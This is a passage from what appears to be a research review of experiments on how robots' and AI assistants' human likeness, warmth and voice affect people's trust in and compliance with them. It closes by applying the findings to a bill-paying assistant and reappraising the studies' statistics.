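The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives the compliance rate as 89.4%. That figure matches 143 of the 160 requests, but no whole number of the 40 visitors. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 visitors poured the juice, so visitors must have carried out about 116 of the other 120 requests. Booth and colleagues write that nobody in this experiment breached digital privacy. That can't be right, because compliance could not have exceeded 75% if all 40 had refused even one of the two laptop requests.

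On these figures, 13 of the 17 refusals were to pour the juice. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness depended on the kind of request, for instance on whether they could undo the effects, as they could by taking letters back out of a bin but not after pouring juice into soil. This is mildly encouraging for payments and deletions. Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people weigh the downsides also fits this finding better than a purely automatic social response does. But pouring juice on a plant is also the most obviously silly of the four requests, and almost everyone was willing to log in, even though looking through someone's private files can't be undone either.

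Participants' written answers may help explain why so many went along with it. Of the 40, 26 said something that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot", such as that they had just followed instructions. Eight mentioned being in an experiment or said they wouldn't normally act this way. The true number may be higher, because the researchers never asked about this directly. Washburn and colleagues add that agreeing to join a study is itself a small favour, and people who grant a small favour tend to grant larger ones. In a classic experiment that they cite, housewives who had answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to let a survey team into their homes a few days later.

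The passers-by at Harvard had not agreed beforehand to take part in a study, and 13 of the 16 who met the plain robot alone left it outside. This suggests the 89.4% is a poor guide to what people do outside a laboratory, although the robot in the house also belonged to a friend, which gave it some standing to make requests that the Turtlebot lacked until it carried cookies. Salem and colleagues had wanted studies of people who didn't know they were taking part, but thought ethical approval would be impossible. Booth and colleagues ran such a study the following spring by asking for consent afterwards.

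Faults lowered people's trust in the Hertfordshire robot but not their compliance. At Harvard, the disguise changed what people did but barely changed their ratings of trust in autonomous systems. Individuals averaged 3.10 out of 5 after meeting the plain robot and 3.06 after meeting the cookie robot. Because the question was about autonomous systems in general, these ratings may not reflect a change in how people saw this particular robot. Across all the trials, people who reported more trust were somewhat more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38). But they gave their ratings after the encounter, so those who helped may have rated robots as more trustworthy to justify what they had done.

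## How much human likeness adds: simulated drone strikes and pooled studies

The robots in the mock fire and Harvard studies did not vary in human likeness. Measuring how much human likeness adds to a machine's influence requires giving people the same advice from machines that differ in how human they seem. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using a simulated task in which a wrong decision could mean firing a missile at civilians.

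### Random advice about a missile

Each participant oversaw a drone that flew to 12 places. At each place they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant enemy fighters and a tilde meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant said which mark it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire or leave. The researchers had shown everyone pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't avoid harm by never firing.

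The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree with the participant in half the trials, whatever the right answer was, so its advice was worthless. It did tell participants when it introduced itself that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. Participants didn't learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, 66 students sat near a life-sized robot with a moving face and arms, and 69 saw an animated version of it projected onto a screen. People changed their judgement in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and kept it in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy was 53.8%. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference, although people who sat near the physical robot rated it slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, against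 3.86 for the projection).

The second experiment had 423 participants, who took part online and met one of three machines.

| Machine | During the task | Changed judgement after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a face and gestures | Spoke and reacted to choices | 67.9% |
| Device with cameras and no face | Spoke and reacted to choices | 68.9% |
| The same device | Showed its verdict in a text box | 65.1% |

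Across all three, people changed their judgement in 67.3% of disagreements and 2.2% of agreements. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. With only two possible answers, a robot that disagrees with a correct person must be wrong, so anyone who always switched to the robot's answer would have been right in only about 35% of these cases. People reversed their decisions about firing at a similar rate (66.7%).

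Disagreement from a machine raised reversals from about 2 in 100 to about 67 in 100, while the two talking machines produced only 3 or 4 more reversals per 100 than the text box. Adding a human-like body to the speech did not increase reversals further. Holbrook and colleagues reasonably argue that even a modest difference matters when lives are at stake and there are many such decisions.

The difference may not be real, though. Each person faced six disagreements, and treating them all as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Even then, the gap between the humanoid and the text box is 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 7. Holbrook and colleagues did find a significant effect on judgements using a more elaborate statistical model. But the effect in their published table has a negative sign, which, on the coding they describe, would mean that people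 gave less weight to disagreement from the talking machines. The sign may be a coding slip. Still, the experiment is much better evidence that any effect of human likeness was small than that it was positive.

### Why people gave way

Most participants acted sensibly given what they believed. Suppose a participant is right with probability *p*, thinks the robot is right with probability *q*, and assumes their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The odds that it is the robot are *q*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *q*), which favour the robot whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Anyone who thinks the robot is better at the task should therefore switch whenever they disagree. In the second experiment, participants on average rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

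Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. That would have been hard, because a good robot would have disagreed almost as often. A person who is right 65% of the time and a good robot that is right 80% of the time would disagree in 41% of trials (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8), or about five out of 12, compared with six for the faulty robot.

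Perceived competence therefore seems to matter more than appearance. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often in both experiments, and all three machines in the second experiment scored about 4 out of 5 for intelligence. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already deferred to it.

People did keep some of their own judgement. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. If first answers were equally accurate in all trials, the percentages from the first experiment imply that people changed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. (The second experiment's percentages don't fit this. Switching at random would have left accuracy at about 45%, and it was 41%.)

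If the talking machines really were more persuasive, human likeness may not be the reason. They were also more insistent. They used phrases such as "I don't agree" and "Thank you for changing your mind", and if someone stuck to their answer, they repeated their disagreement just before the decision to fire. The text-only machine gave its verdict once, and might have been just as persuasive if it had argued back. It wasn't purely text either, because it had explained the task aloud at the start. People rated it 2.30 out of 5 for human likeness, only slightly below the humanoid's 2.61, so a large difference in behaviour would have been surprising.

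The confidence ratings suggest that the humanoid put some social pressure on people. Those who kept their answer when the humanoid disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.1 points when the text box disagreed. But people who switched to the humanoid's answer gained only 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the text box. The humanoid seems to have made disagreeing less comfortable without being more convincing. Politeness could explain this pattern more easily than a belief that the humanoid was better at the task.

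People who had first seen civilians were also less willing to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. This resistance may not extend to an assistant's proposals, because paying an electrician doesn't feel like harming anyone, even when the account number is wrong.

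A human-like body may matter more in other tasks. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that trust depends on how well a machine's features seem to suit its job, and sorting photographs doesn't require a face. In *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would trust robots with pets, children, valuables, passwords and credit card numbers. The Debrief, a news site, reports that people trusted humanoid robots significantly more than other kinds.

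The drone task also gave people no way to check. They could no longer see the marked photographs, so they had to rely on their memory or on the robot. The experiment therefore measures whether people accept output and approve actions, but not whether they verify. Unlike these participants, someone who can open an invoice with one click is able to check it.

### Reported trust changes more than behaviour

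A single task can't show how much human likeness matters in general. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants. A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The scale here is the effect size *d*:

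*d* = (average with the human-like machine − average with the plain machine) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. In the drone experiment, the humanoid's rating for human likeness was 0.31 points above the text-only machine's. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of about 1.08 gives a *d* of about 0.29. By convention, researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

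Roesler and colleagues found an effect of 0.73 on reported trust and 0.32 on behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who met a human-like robot reported more trust than 77% of those who met a plain one. The figure for behaviour is 63%, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect on how safe people felt was 0.17, with an interval that included zero, and human likeness had no consistent effect on how well people performed their tasks.

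A standard conversion from percentages puts the drone results on the same scale. The difference between the humanoid and the text box is about 0.07, well below the pooled figure for behaviour, while the difference between a machine that disagrees and one that agrees is about 2.5.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.32 fits Lee and See's account, in which an attitude leads to action only if circumstances allow. But the two averages come from partly different sets of studies, so they don't show that people who reported more trust failed to act on it. Experiments that measure both in the same people give more direct evidence. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes an investment game with six levels of facial realism. Players preferred the more realistic faces but entrusted no more money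 to them. In other experiments the paper cites, human-like features had no effect on how people used a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that looked for potholes or an industrial robot.

There are exceptions. Young people trusted and relied on a medical app more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, though older people did not.

Part of the gap may arise because it is easier to give the expected answer on a questionnaire than to risk a worse result in a task. Carter and colleagues also describe an older meta-analysis, by Yee and others, of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. It found no such gap, as having a human-like face explained about 2% of the variation in both reported trust and behavioural measures such as task performance. Each effect corresponds to a *d* of about 0.29, close to the 0.32 that Roesler and colleagues found for behaviour. Yee and others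 worried that even these small effects might exist largely because participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted.

People can guess a study's purpose most easily when they see several versions of a machine. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a study of medical chatbots, each participant rated agents with high, medium and low human likeness. After the analysis removed stable differences between people and the effects of the other factor, appearance accounted for about 90% of the remaining variation in trust ratings. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, by contrast, people trusted a human-like counsellor and a machine-like one about equally, and rated the machine-like one as more human. A customer who has used only one payment assistant has nothing to compare its face with, so the large effect in the medical chatbot study is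 probably a poor guide to how that customer will behave.

### What an average can hide

The results of the studies that Roesler and colleagues pooled varied far more than chance would explain. This variation, called heterogeneity, means that the true effect differs between settings. If the effect on behaviour averages 0.32 and has a standard deviation of 0.4 between settings (the standard deviation is invented for illustration), human likeness would make people less inclined to go along with the machine in about one setting in five. Some experiments have found lower compliance with a more human-like machine.

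Behaviour changed reliably only when the human-like feature served the task. For example, if a factory robot's eyes turn towards the part it is about to pick up, a worker beside it can see where to keep their hands. If the eyes are painted on, the worker may find the robot more pleasant but can't use them to tell where it will reach.

Newer meta-analyses mostly cover trust and acceptance, so they provide less evidence about behaviour, and their findings on trust are not fully consistent. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined 44 effects on trust from 4,147 people and found that social cues had a small effect overall, although faces and movements had medium to large ones. This average may be lower than Roesler and colleagues' partly because researchers who vary a single cue often compare two fairly human-like robots, such as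 one with a human voice and one with a synthetic voice.

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) covered 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human likeness and trust. The correlation was stronger for software agents than for physical robots, for remote interaction than for meetings in person, and for machines in a servant's role than for those acting as partners. An assistant that pays bills from a phone fits all three stronger categories. Studies of robots may therefore understate how much a human-like manner raises trust in such an assistant, but we can't infer from them how much the extra trust would affect whether someone opens the invoice.

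*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which used data on more than 119,000 people, also listed human likeness among the characteristics that influence whether people accept AI. But a person could gladly use an AI assistant and still check its work, even reading every invoice. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study across several countries, found that making an AI system more human-like doesn't have the same effect on trust in every country.

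### A face, a tone of voice and a foggy sea

Carter and colleagues have a theory about why human-like features so often fail to change behaviour. Their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) defines trust as confidence in one's ability to predict when a machine will fail. A human-like face may raise expectations at first, but experience soon corrects them. The theory predicts that a human-like feature will help people judge when to use the machine's advice only if it helps them predict when that advice is wrong.

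The researchers tested this with 98 students and included 93 in the analysis. The students looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 ships and classified each one by type and heading. For each ship, an adviser called SAM gave an answer, which the students could accept or replace with their own. SAM was right for half the ships overall. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers had told the students that SAM did badly in poor visibility, and the students learned after every ship whether their answer was correct.

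Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot face, which 50 online workers had picked from ten as the most competent and trustworthy. Others saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. SAM also spoke in one of three voices. The first was a monotone. The second rose and fell like natural speech, but at random, so its intonation carried no meaning. The third sounded certain when SAM was right, and rose as if asking a question when SAM was wrong.

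The researchers measured how well students told good advice from bad with a statistic called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which is unrelated to the effect size *d*:

*d*′ = *z*(share of correct advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts 85% of correct advice and 15% of wrong advice has a *d*′ of about 2.1, and someone who accepts both at the same rate has a *d*′ of zero.

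| SAM's design | Average *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Camera lens | 2.87 |
| Humanoid face | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 2.06 |
| Random intonation | 2.16 |
| Intonation that matched SAM's accuracy | 4.54 |

As HATEM predicted, the face made no real difference. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if the face had no effect as if it had one, and reported trust was 4.93 with either picture. The informative voice had a very large effect. A *d*′ of 4.54 corresponds to accepting about 99% of the correct advice and about 1% of the wrong advice.

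The result for the face is weaker than it looks, because students who saw it didn't rate SAM as any more human-like than those who saw the lens. The face got a higher rating only when Carter and colleagues showed both pictures to 17 other people. The same problem affects *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, an experiment with an industrial robot. Presenting the robot in human terms didn't change people's initial trust, but it also didn't make the robot seem more human.

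The random voice is a better test. Students rated it nearly a full standard deviation more human-like than the monotone voice, but they were no better at judging when to accept its advice.

Even this doesn't rule out an effect on caution, because *d*′ doesn't measure how willing people are to accept advice in general. Someone who accepts 93% of correct advice and 7% of wrong advice has a *d*′ of 3, as does someone who accepts 98% and 16%. A friendly face could therefore more than double the number of wrong payments a user approves without changing *d*′. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare the two acceptance rates separately.

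The comparison also unfairly favoured the informative voice, because its tone always correctly indicated whether SAM was right, and the researchers had trained the students who heard it to recognise the difference. A red light that came on whenever SAM was wrong might have helped just as much. The experiment shows that people make good use of reliable information about errors from a human-like voice, but it doesn't show that the voice needs to be human-like. An assistant that reads out every account number in the same cheerful tone would be more like the monotone SAM, however human it sounded.

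The trust students reported in questionnaires was related to how well they used SAM only when its voice carried information about when it would fail. Among students who heard this informative voice, those who reported more trust were also better at telling good advice from bad, with a correlation of 0.57. (The published paper gives the same figure for another correlation in this group, so one of the two may be an error.) Among those who heard random intonation, the correlation was zero.

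### Competence and warmth, varied separately

None of these experiments varied warmth separately from human likeness and competence. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) came closer, with two online studies of about 155 people each. Participants watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a commercial service robot, playing a shell game, in which a player hides an object under one of three shells and shuffles them.

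In the competence study, Pepper guessed the right shell either three times in four or one time in four. In the warmth study, it advised a human player. The warm version sympathised when the player lost, gave correct advice and cheered when they won. The cold version belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when they lost. Each study also varied human likeness. Some participants saw the robot with a name, a voice and gestures, and others saw it unnamed, showing its answers on a tablet.

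Participants then rated how much faith they would have in the robot's decisions and how trustworthy it seemed. The published averages give these effect sizes:

| Difference between versions | Faith in its decisions | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Right three times out of four, not once | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Helped the player, not misled them | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| Name, voice and gestures, not text | Not significant | Not significant |

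Competence increased people's faith in the robot's decisions more than warmth did, but warmth did more to make the robot seem trustworthy. The sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable, because we can't say how much cheating is equivalent to two extra wrong guesses. But the pattern makes sense, because someone can think a robot is honest without wanting it to make their decisions. Even the warm robot scored only 3.40 out of 7 for faith in its decisions.

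Making the robot more human-like did not significantly change trust in either study, though the change was modest and the robot already had a head, arms and a face. In the competence study, participants rated the more human-like version as somewhat more competent (3.79 out of 7, against 3.35), even though both versions guessed equally well. This supports Ibrahim and colleagues' warning that human-like language can change how capable a system seems.

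The warmth result has limited relevance to friendly interfaces because warmth here meant that the robot was on the player's side. The cold robot deliberately gave bad advice, so people were right to trust it less, and a polite manner would not have made it more trustworthy. Adding praise and emojis to a payment assistant doesn't change its accuracy or whether it serves the user's interests. To isolate the effect of a friendly manner, both robots would have to give the same advice. Christoforakos and colleagues also measured only what people said after watching someone else play, and they call for future studies to measure behaviour.

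Two other experiments come closer to testing manner alone. Xu and colleagues describe one in which the robot Pepper used either warm or cold language. People liked the warm version more, and the warmth partly offset the harm that Pepper's mistakes did to their opinion of it. *Talking body*, a study of voices and bodies in artificial agents, cites another in which a "smiling voice" raised trust and sustained it despite evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy. If the same happens with an assistant, a cheerful apology after a wrong payment could keep a user from taking the extra care they should.

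Warmth may also affect trust more when a machine seems human. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of earlier research, reports that warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, and less in machine-like ones. Christoforakos and colleagues found a similar pattern with a robot. Each extra point of perceived competence was associated with 0.47 more points of perceived trustworthiness among participants who saw the robot as completely machine-like, and 0.23 among those who saw it as very human-like. For perceived warmth, the figures were 0.34 and 0.58. These analyses were exploratory, only just reached statistical significance, and compared people's impressions rather than randomly assigned designs. But if the pattern is real, giving an assistant a human voice could make users pay more attention to how kind it seems and less to whether it gets things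 right.

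## Human-sounding voices in quizzes and self-driving cars

People never see many of the assistants they talk to, so a voice may be an assistant's only human-like feature. Experiments on its effects have had mixed results. In an online quiz run at Leiden University, people changed their answers more often when an assistant gave hints in a human voice than when it wrote them. At Georgia Tech, people liked a human-sounding agent more than a robotic-sounding one but went along with it less. In an older experiment with a self-driving car, a human voice kept people calmer during a crash, though that isn't the same as making them obey.

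### A quiz with misleading hints

Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, took their idea from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated that answer 37% of the time, an effect psychologists call conformity. Schreuter and colleagues wanted to know whether a single assistant without a body could produce it.

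The 163 participants took a general knowledge quiz of 20 multiple-choice questions on their own phones and computers, with 30 seconds for each question. After each first answer, the assistant gave a hint, and the participant answered again. The assistant never confirmed a first answer, even a correct one. When the question was how many rings are on the Olympic flag, which has five, the hint was that the rings represent continents and that there are seven continents. When people correctly chose Shanghai as the largest of four cities, the assistant gave them the population of Beijing.

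One group read the hints, a second heard them in a standard Apple computer voice, and a third heard them from a voice actor, who sometimes added an "oh" or "uhm". The actor didn't know the questions and read each line as neutrally as possible, so her voice was human-like but not especially warm. People changed 19.4% of their answers when they read the hints, 23.1% when they heard the computer voice and 30.0% when they heard the actor. Over 20 questions, people who heard the actor changed about two more answers than people who read the hints.

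| Comparison | Difference in answers changed (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice minus text | 10.6 | 1.3 to 19.9 |
| Human voice minus robotic voice | 6.9 | −2.5 to 16.2 |
| Robotic voice minus text | 3.7 | −5.6 to 13.1 |

Only the difference between the human voice and text is statistically significant. Schreuter and colleagues first conclude that the sound of a voice doesn't affect conformity and later that the two voice groups differ, but the data support neither conclusion. If the true gap between the voices were 6.9 points, an experiment of this size, analysed this way, would detect it only about one time in four. Schreuter and colleagues cite an earlier trivia experiment by Lee in which people conformed more to a human-sounding voice than to a robotic one.

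Part of the gap between voice and text may come from attention, because participants can skim past a written hint, but the recordings played automatically. The robotic voice also played automatically, yet it gained only 3.7 points over text. If these estimates are about right, being audible explains roughly a third of the human voice's lead over text.

The researchers counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the experiment shows how easily people gave way, not how often the assistant misled them. It also had no group that answered twice without a hint, so some of the 19.4% might have changed their answers anyway.

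Schreuter and colleagues suggest that people deferred to the assistant because they thought it could look things up. That would apply equally to all three versions, so it can't explain why the human voice influenced people most. They also suggest that people identify more with a voice that resembles their own, but they didn't measure this. People who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often, which is consistent with the others overestimating what the assistant knew.

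### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and for some of these people the car was called Iris, was referred to as female and spoke in a recorded human voice. Participants rated their car after a drive of about six minutes. During a second drive another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash that the researchers had designed to be unavoidable. (One person, in an ordinary car, avoided it.)

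The numbers in brackets are effect sizes (*d*).

| Measure | Iris compared with the nameless self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Seemed to have a humanlike mind | Higher (0.65) |
| Liking | No significant difference |
| Reported trust | No significant difference |
| Calmness in the crash | Higher (0.68) |
| Blame for the crash | Lower (0.44) |

Waytz and colleagues write in their discussion that people reported trusting Iris more, but the difference in trust ratings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). It became significant only when the researchers averaged those ratings with the measures of calmness. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest rise in reported trust.

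Calmness here combines the change in heart rate with ratings from 42 students, who watched videos of the crash and judged how startled each person looked. Waytz and colleagues treat it as a behavioural measure of trust because they expect people who trust a car to be more relaxed in an accident. One reason to doubt this is that people in the nameless self-driving car reported far more trust than people in the ordinary car but were not significantly calmer. A familiar voice may soothe people without making them trust the car more.

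People in the nameless car heard nearly the same script as Iris's passengers, but from the experimenter, so Iris can't have calmed people by giving them more information. Everyone in a self-driving car therefore heard a human voice, and the two groups differed in whether that voice seemed to belong to the car. Having an experimenter talk to them may also have made people in the nameless car tenser.

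The most useful measure for this report is how long people looked away from the simulator during the second drive, because it is a direct test of vigilance. In both self-driving cars, people looked away less than 3% of the time. Iris's passengers kept watching the road, but they were in an unfamiliar machine for six minutes with a camera on them, and they might behave differently after months of commuting. The script also suggested when to switch on the self-driving features, but the main results don't include how readily people followed Iris's suggestions, which would have been a better test of compliance than heart rate.

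The finding on blame also doesn't show that users would forgive a pleasant payment assistant for its own mistakes, such as misreading an invoice. Waytz and colleagues expected people to blame Iris less because the other driver had clearly caused the crash, and people give a driver who seems competent the benefit of the doubt when someone else hits them.

Morgan and colleagues (2024) later tested related features with about 190 people, using a simulated self-driving car that had an accident. They compared a voice alone with a voice plus a humanoid robot, and varied how conversational the speech was. Neither feature significantly affected trust in the situation or blame of the car. The car spoke with or without the robot, so this doesn't directly contradict the result for Iris, but it does suggest that once a car talks, making it more human-like has little further effect.

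### Liked more and followed less

Four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who completed a doctorate in psychology at Georgia Tech in 2025, provide the opposite case. According to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025), all four used an AI voice agent at two extremes of human likeness and social intelligence. The abstract gives the direction of the results but no sample or effect sizes, so they can't be compared precisely with the Leiden figures.

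The first experiment was a trivia task much like the Leiden quiz. People answered a question, learned the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), a news article about the research, reports that the more human-like people rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. Scott-Sharoni had expected them to listen more to an agent they liked.

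The second experiment used moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People again preferred the human-like agent but followed the robotic one more. This held whether or not the agent behaved morally. A robotic manner therefore seems to have made people more willing to follow moral advice, good or bad, rather than better at judging it.

In the third experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma with the agent. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more points in that round, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. Someone who responds to one betrayal by defecting from then on may therefore lower their own score. People with the human-like agent cooperated less over time and retaliated even though it lowered their score, while people with the robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate.

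Cooperation in a game is not a direct measure of caution, because a player can defect out of resentment without paying more attention to whether anything is wrong. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed evidence on cooperation, including an experiment in which human-like discussion with a computer made people more willing to cooperate with it. Still, the retaliation fits well with the results for the car called Iris. People blamed Iris less for a crash that someone else had caused, whereas they punished the human-like player for something it had done itself. A human-like manner could plausibly reduce blame for a machine that is clearly innocent and increase punishment for one that isn't, though none of these experiments tested both with the same machine.

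The fourth experiment, in a simulated automated car, was the most directly relevant to safety and had the least clear result. People consistently preferred the human-like agent, but they didn't consistently obey either agent. How far they complied depended on the agent, its driving style and what was happening on the road. The news article nevertheless concludes that "When safety and compliance are the point, robotic beats relatable." That may be true of moral advice about restaurant bills, but the driving experiment doesn't support it for safety.

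The article's headline and opening are also about friendliness, but the experiments compared a human-like agent with a robotic one. Because Scott-Sharoni varied social intelligence along with human likeness, the results can't show which one made people less compliant.

### Can both sets of results be right?

The significant Leiden result is for a human voice against text, while Georgia Tech compared a human-like agent with a robotic-sounding one. In the Leiden data, the human voice was ahead of the robotic one by 6.9 points, and the interval extends only as far as a 2.5-point lead for the robotic voice. This leaves little room for the possibility that, in quizzes, people follow a robotic voice more than a human one, even if they follow both more than text.

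A better explanation for the trivia results is that the Georgia Tech finding depends on how human-like people *rated* the agent. Schreuter and colleagues assigned people to a voice at random, so the voice came before the changed answers. A rating, however, can depend on the answers the agent gives. Someone who hears an implausible answer will keep their own, and may also decide that the agent is fairly human, because people expect computers to get facts right. That would produce Scott-Sharoni's pattern even if the voice had no effect.

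People's ratings of how human a machine seems depend on what it does as well as how it sounds. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams* (2023), twenty teams, each with at least three people and one voice-only agent, worked on a problem. Making the agent more helpful made it seem more or less human, depending on whether it had a human voice. Helpfulness also changed trust and team performance, but the humanness of the voice did not.

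This removes most of the conflict over trivia, but it can't explain the moral judgements, where the abstract compares the two agents themselves. Perhaps voices work differently when there is no fact to look up, but earlier research suggests the opposite pattern. Schreuter and colleagues describe work by Nicholas Hertz in which people preferred machines as advisers on analytical tasks and humans on social ones, and conformed more on social tasks as the adviser became more human-like. On that basis, a human-like agent should do well with a restaurant bill and badly in a quiz. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that it did badly with the bill, and the human voice did better in the Leiden quiz, which is about as analytical as such tasks get. However, a moral dilemma may not count as a social task in Hertz's sense. People may want a human's help to read someone's feelings without wanting a human-sounding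 machine to tell them to be honest.

A task's difficulty may matter more than its type. The similarly titled *Mind in the Machine* (2018) reviews several conformity experiments with computers, robots and virtual humans, and concludes that people conformed more to all three when the task was hard or the agent seemed competent. Schreuter and colleagues chose questions with at least two tempting answers. If the Georgia Tech questions were easier, or the agent's answers were obviously wrong more often, people would have conformed less to begin with, leaving less conformity for any voice to increase.

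### Does sounding like a machine give advice more authority?

Scott-Sharoni's own explanation is automation bias, which Georgia Tech's news article describes as people seeing machines as more objective than humans. On this account, a robotic voice reminds people that they are dealing with a machine, so they trust its advice as they would a calculator's, while a human-like voice makes them treat the same advice as someone's opinion, which they feel free to ignore.

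The dissertation abstract has a more complicated version, in which automation bias strengthens the social habits that people apply to computers. In this version, people unconsciously expect more of a human-like agent than of a robotic one or even another person. When it falls short, they react as they would to a disappointing colleague.

These two explanations differ on when the robotic voice should have an advantage. If people credit machines with objectivity, it should have one from the start, even over a human-like agent that never makes a mistake. If people are disappointed by the human-like agent, that agent should lose influence only after it has let someone down. The prisoner's dilemma results fit disappointment better, because cooperation with the human-like agent declined over time. The moral task results fit objectivity better, because an agent that behaved well should have disappointed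 fewer people, yet they still followed it less than the robotic one. An experiment could settle this by giving each voice to both a reliable and an unreliable agent and tracking compliance from the first answer.

The Leiden quiz results fit poorly with the objectivity version. A hint in a text box is about as machine-like as advice can be, and it changed the fewest minds. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people deferred to a text box about as often as to a talking humanoid. People paying less attention to text could explain these results, but the theory would still predict that a robotic voice is more persuasive than a human one. Neither the Leiden quiz nor Lee's showed any sign of that.

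*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, included a check of two speaking styles with 61 people. The human-like style made the advisers seem to have more intention, emotion and personality, but it made no significant difference to how competent they seemed. If that holds generally, a robotic voice's authority can't come from seeming more competent. However, a sample of 61 could have missed a moderate difference. People might also think a human-like adviser is competent but less objective, because they suspect it of having an agenda.

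For now, the claim that people obey AI more when its manner is machine-like rests mainly on one experiment with moral judgements. My reading of this evidence would be wrong if the full effect on those judgements turned out to be large.

### When less obedience is safer

The trade-off between missed hazards and mistaken actions, which came up with the polite and rude robots, also applies to voices. Let *w* be the share of a machine's suggestions that are wrong, *H* the harm from following a wrong one, and *B* the benefit from following a right one. If a change of voice makes people less likely to follow right and wrong suggestions by the same amount, they are better off when

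*wH* > (1 − *w*)*B*.

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the electrician, and 2% of its proposals are wrong. A wrong payment loses 500 pounds, and a correct one made today saves a late fee of 5 pounds. On average, following a proposal loses 10 pounds through wrong payments and saves 4.90 through correct ones, so a voice that people obey less would protect them. Now suppose the assistant warns that the account number has changed. A false alarm costs perhaps a pound for a phone call, while a true warning saves 500. Even if half of these warnings are false alarms, following one costs 50p on average and saves 250 pounds, so a voice that people obey less would lose them money.

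A car that tells its driver to take the wheel is like the assistant that gives a warning, as long as the car is usually right. The news article gives the example of robotic guide dogs, whose users need to follow the dog's directions. Calmness may help a driver steer better after a shock, or it may delay them in realising that they need to steer at all. The crash with Iris couldn't show which happens, because there was nothing useful anyone could do.

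A developer who took the Georgia Tech results at face value might therefore give an assistant a human-like voice for proposing payments and a robotic one for warnings. If the Leiden quiz is the better guide to how people treat an assistant's suggestions, users would then approve more wrong payments and ignore more true warnings.

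## A warm chatbot that gives wrong answers

In the drone task and the Leiden quiz, people had little or no chance to check the machine's output, but chatbot users can usually search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a warm or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time, let them search the web freely and logged the pages they opened. The experiment measured both whether each person checked the chatbot's answers and whether they accepted them.

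### The same answer in two tones

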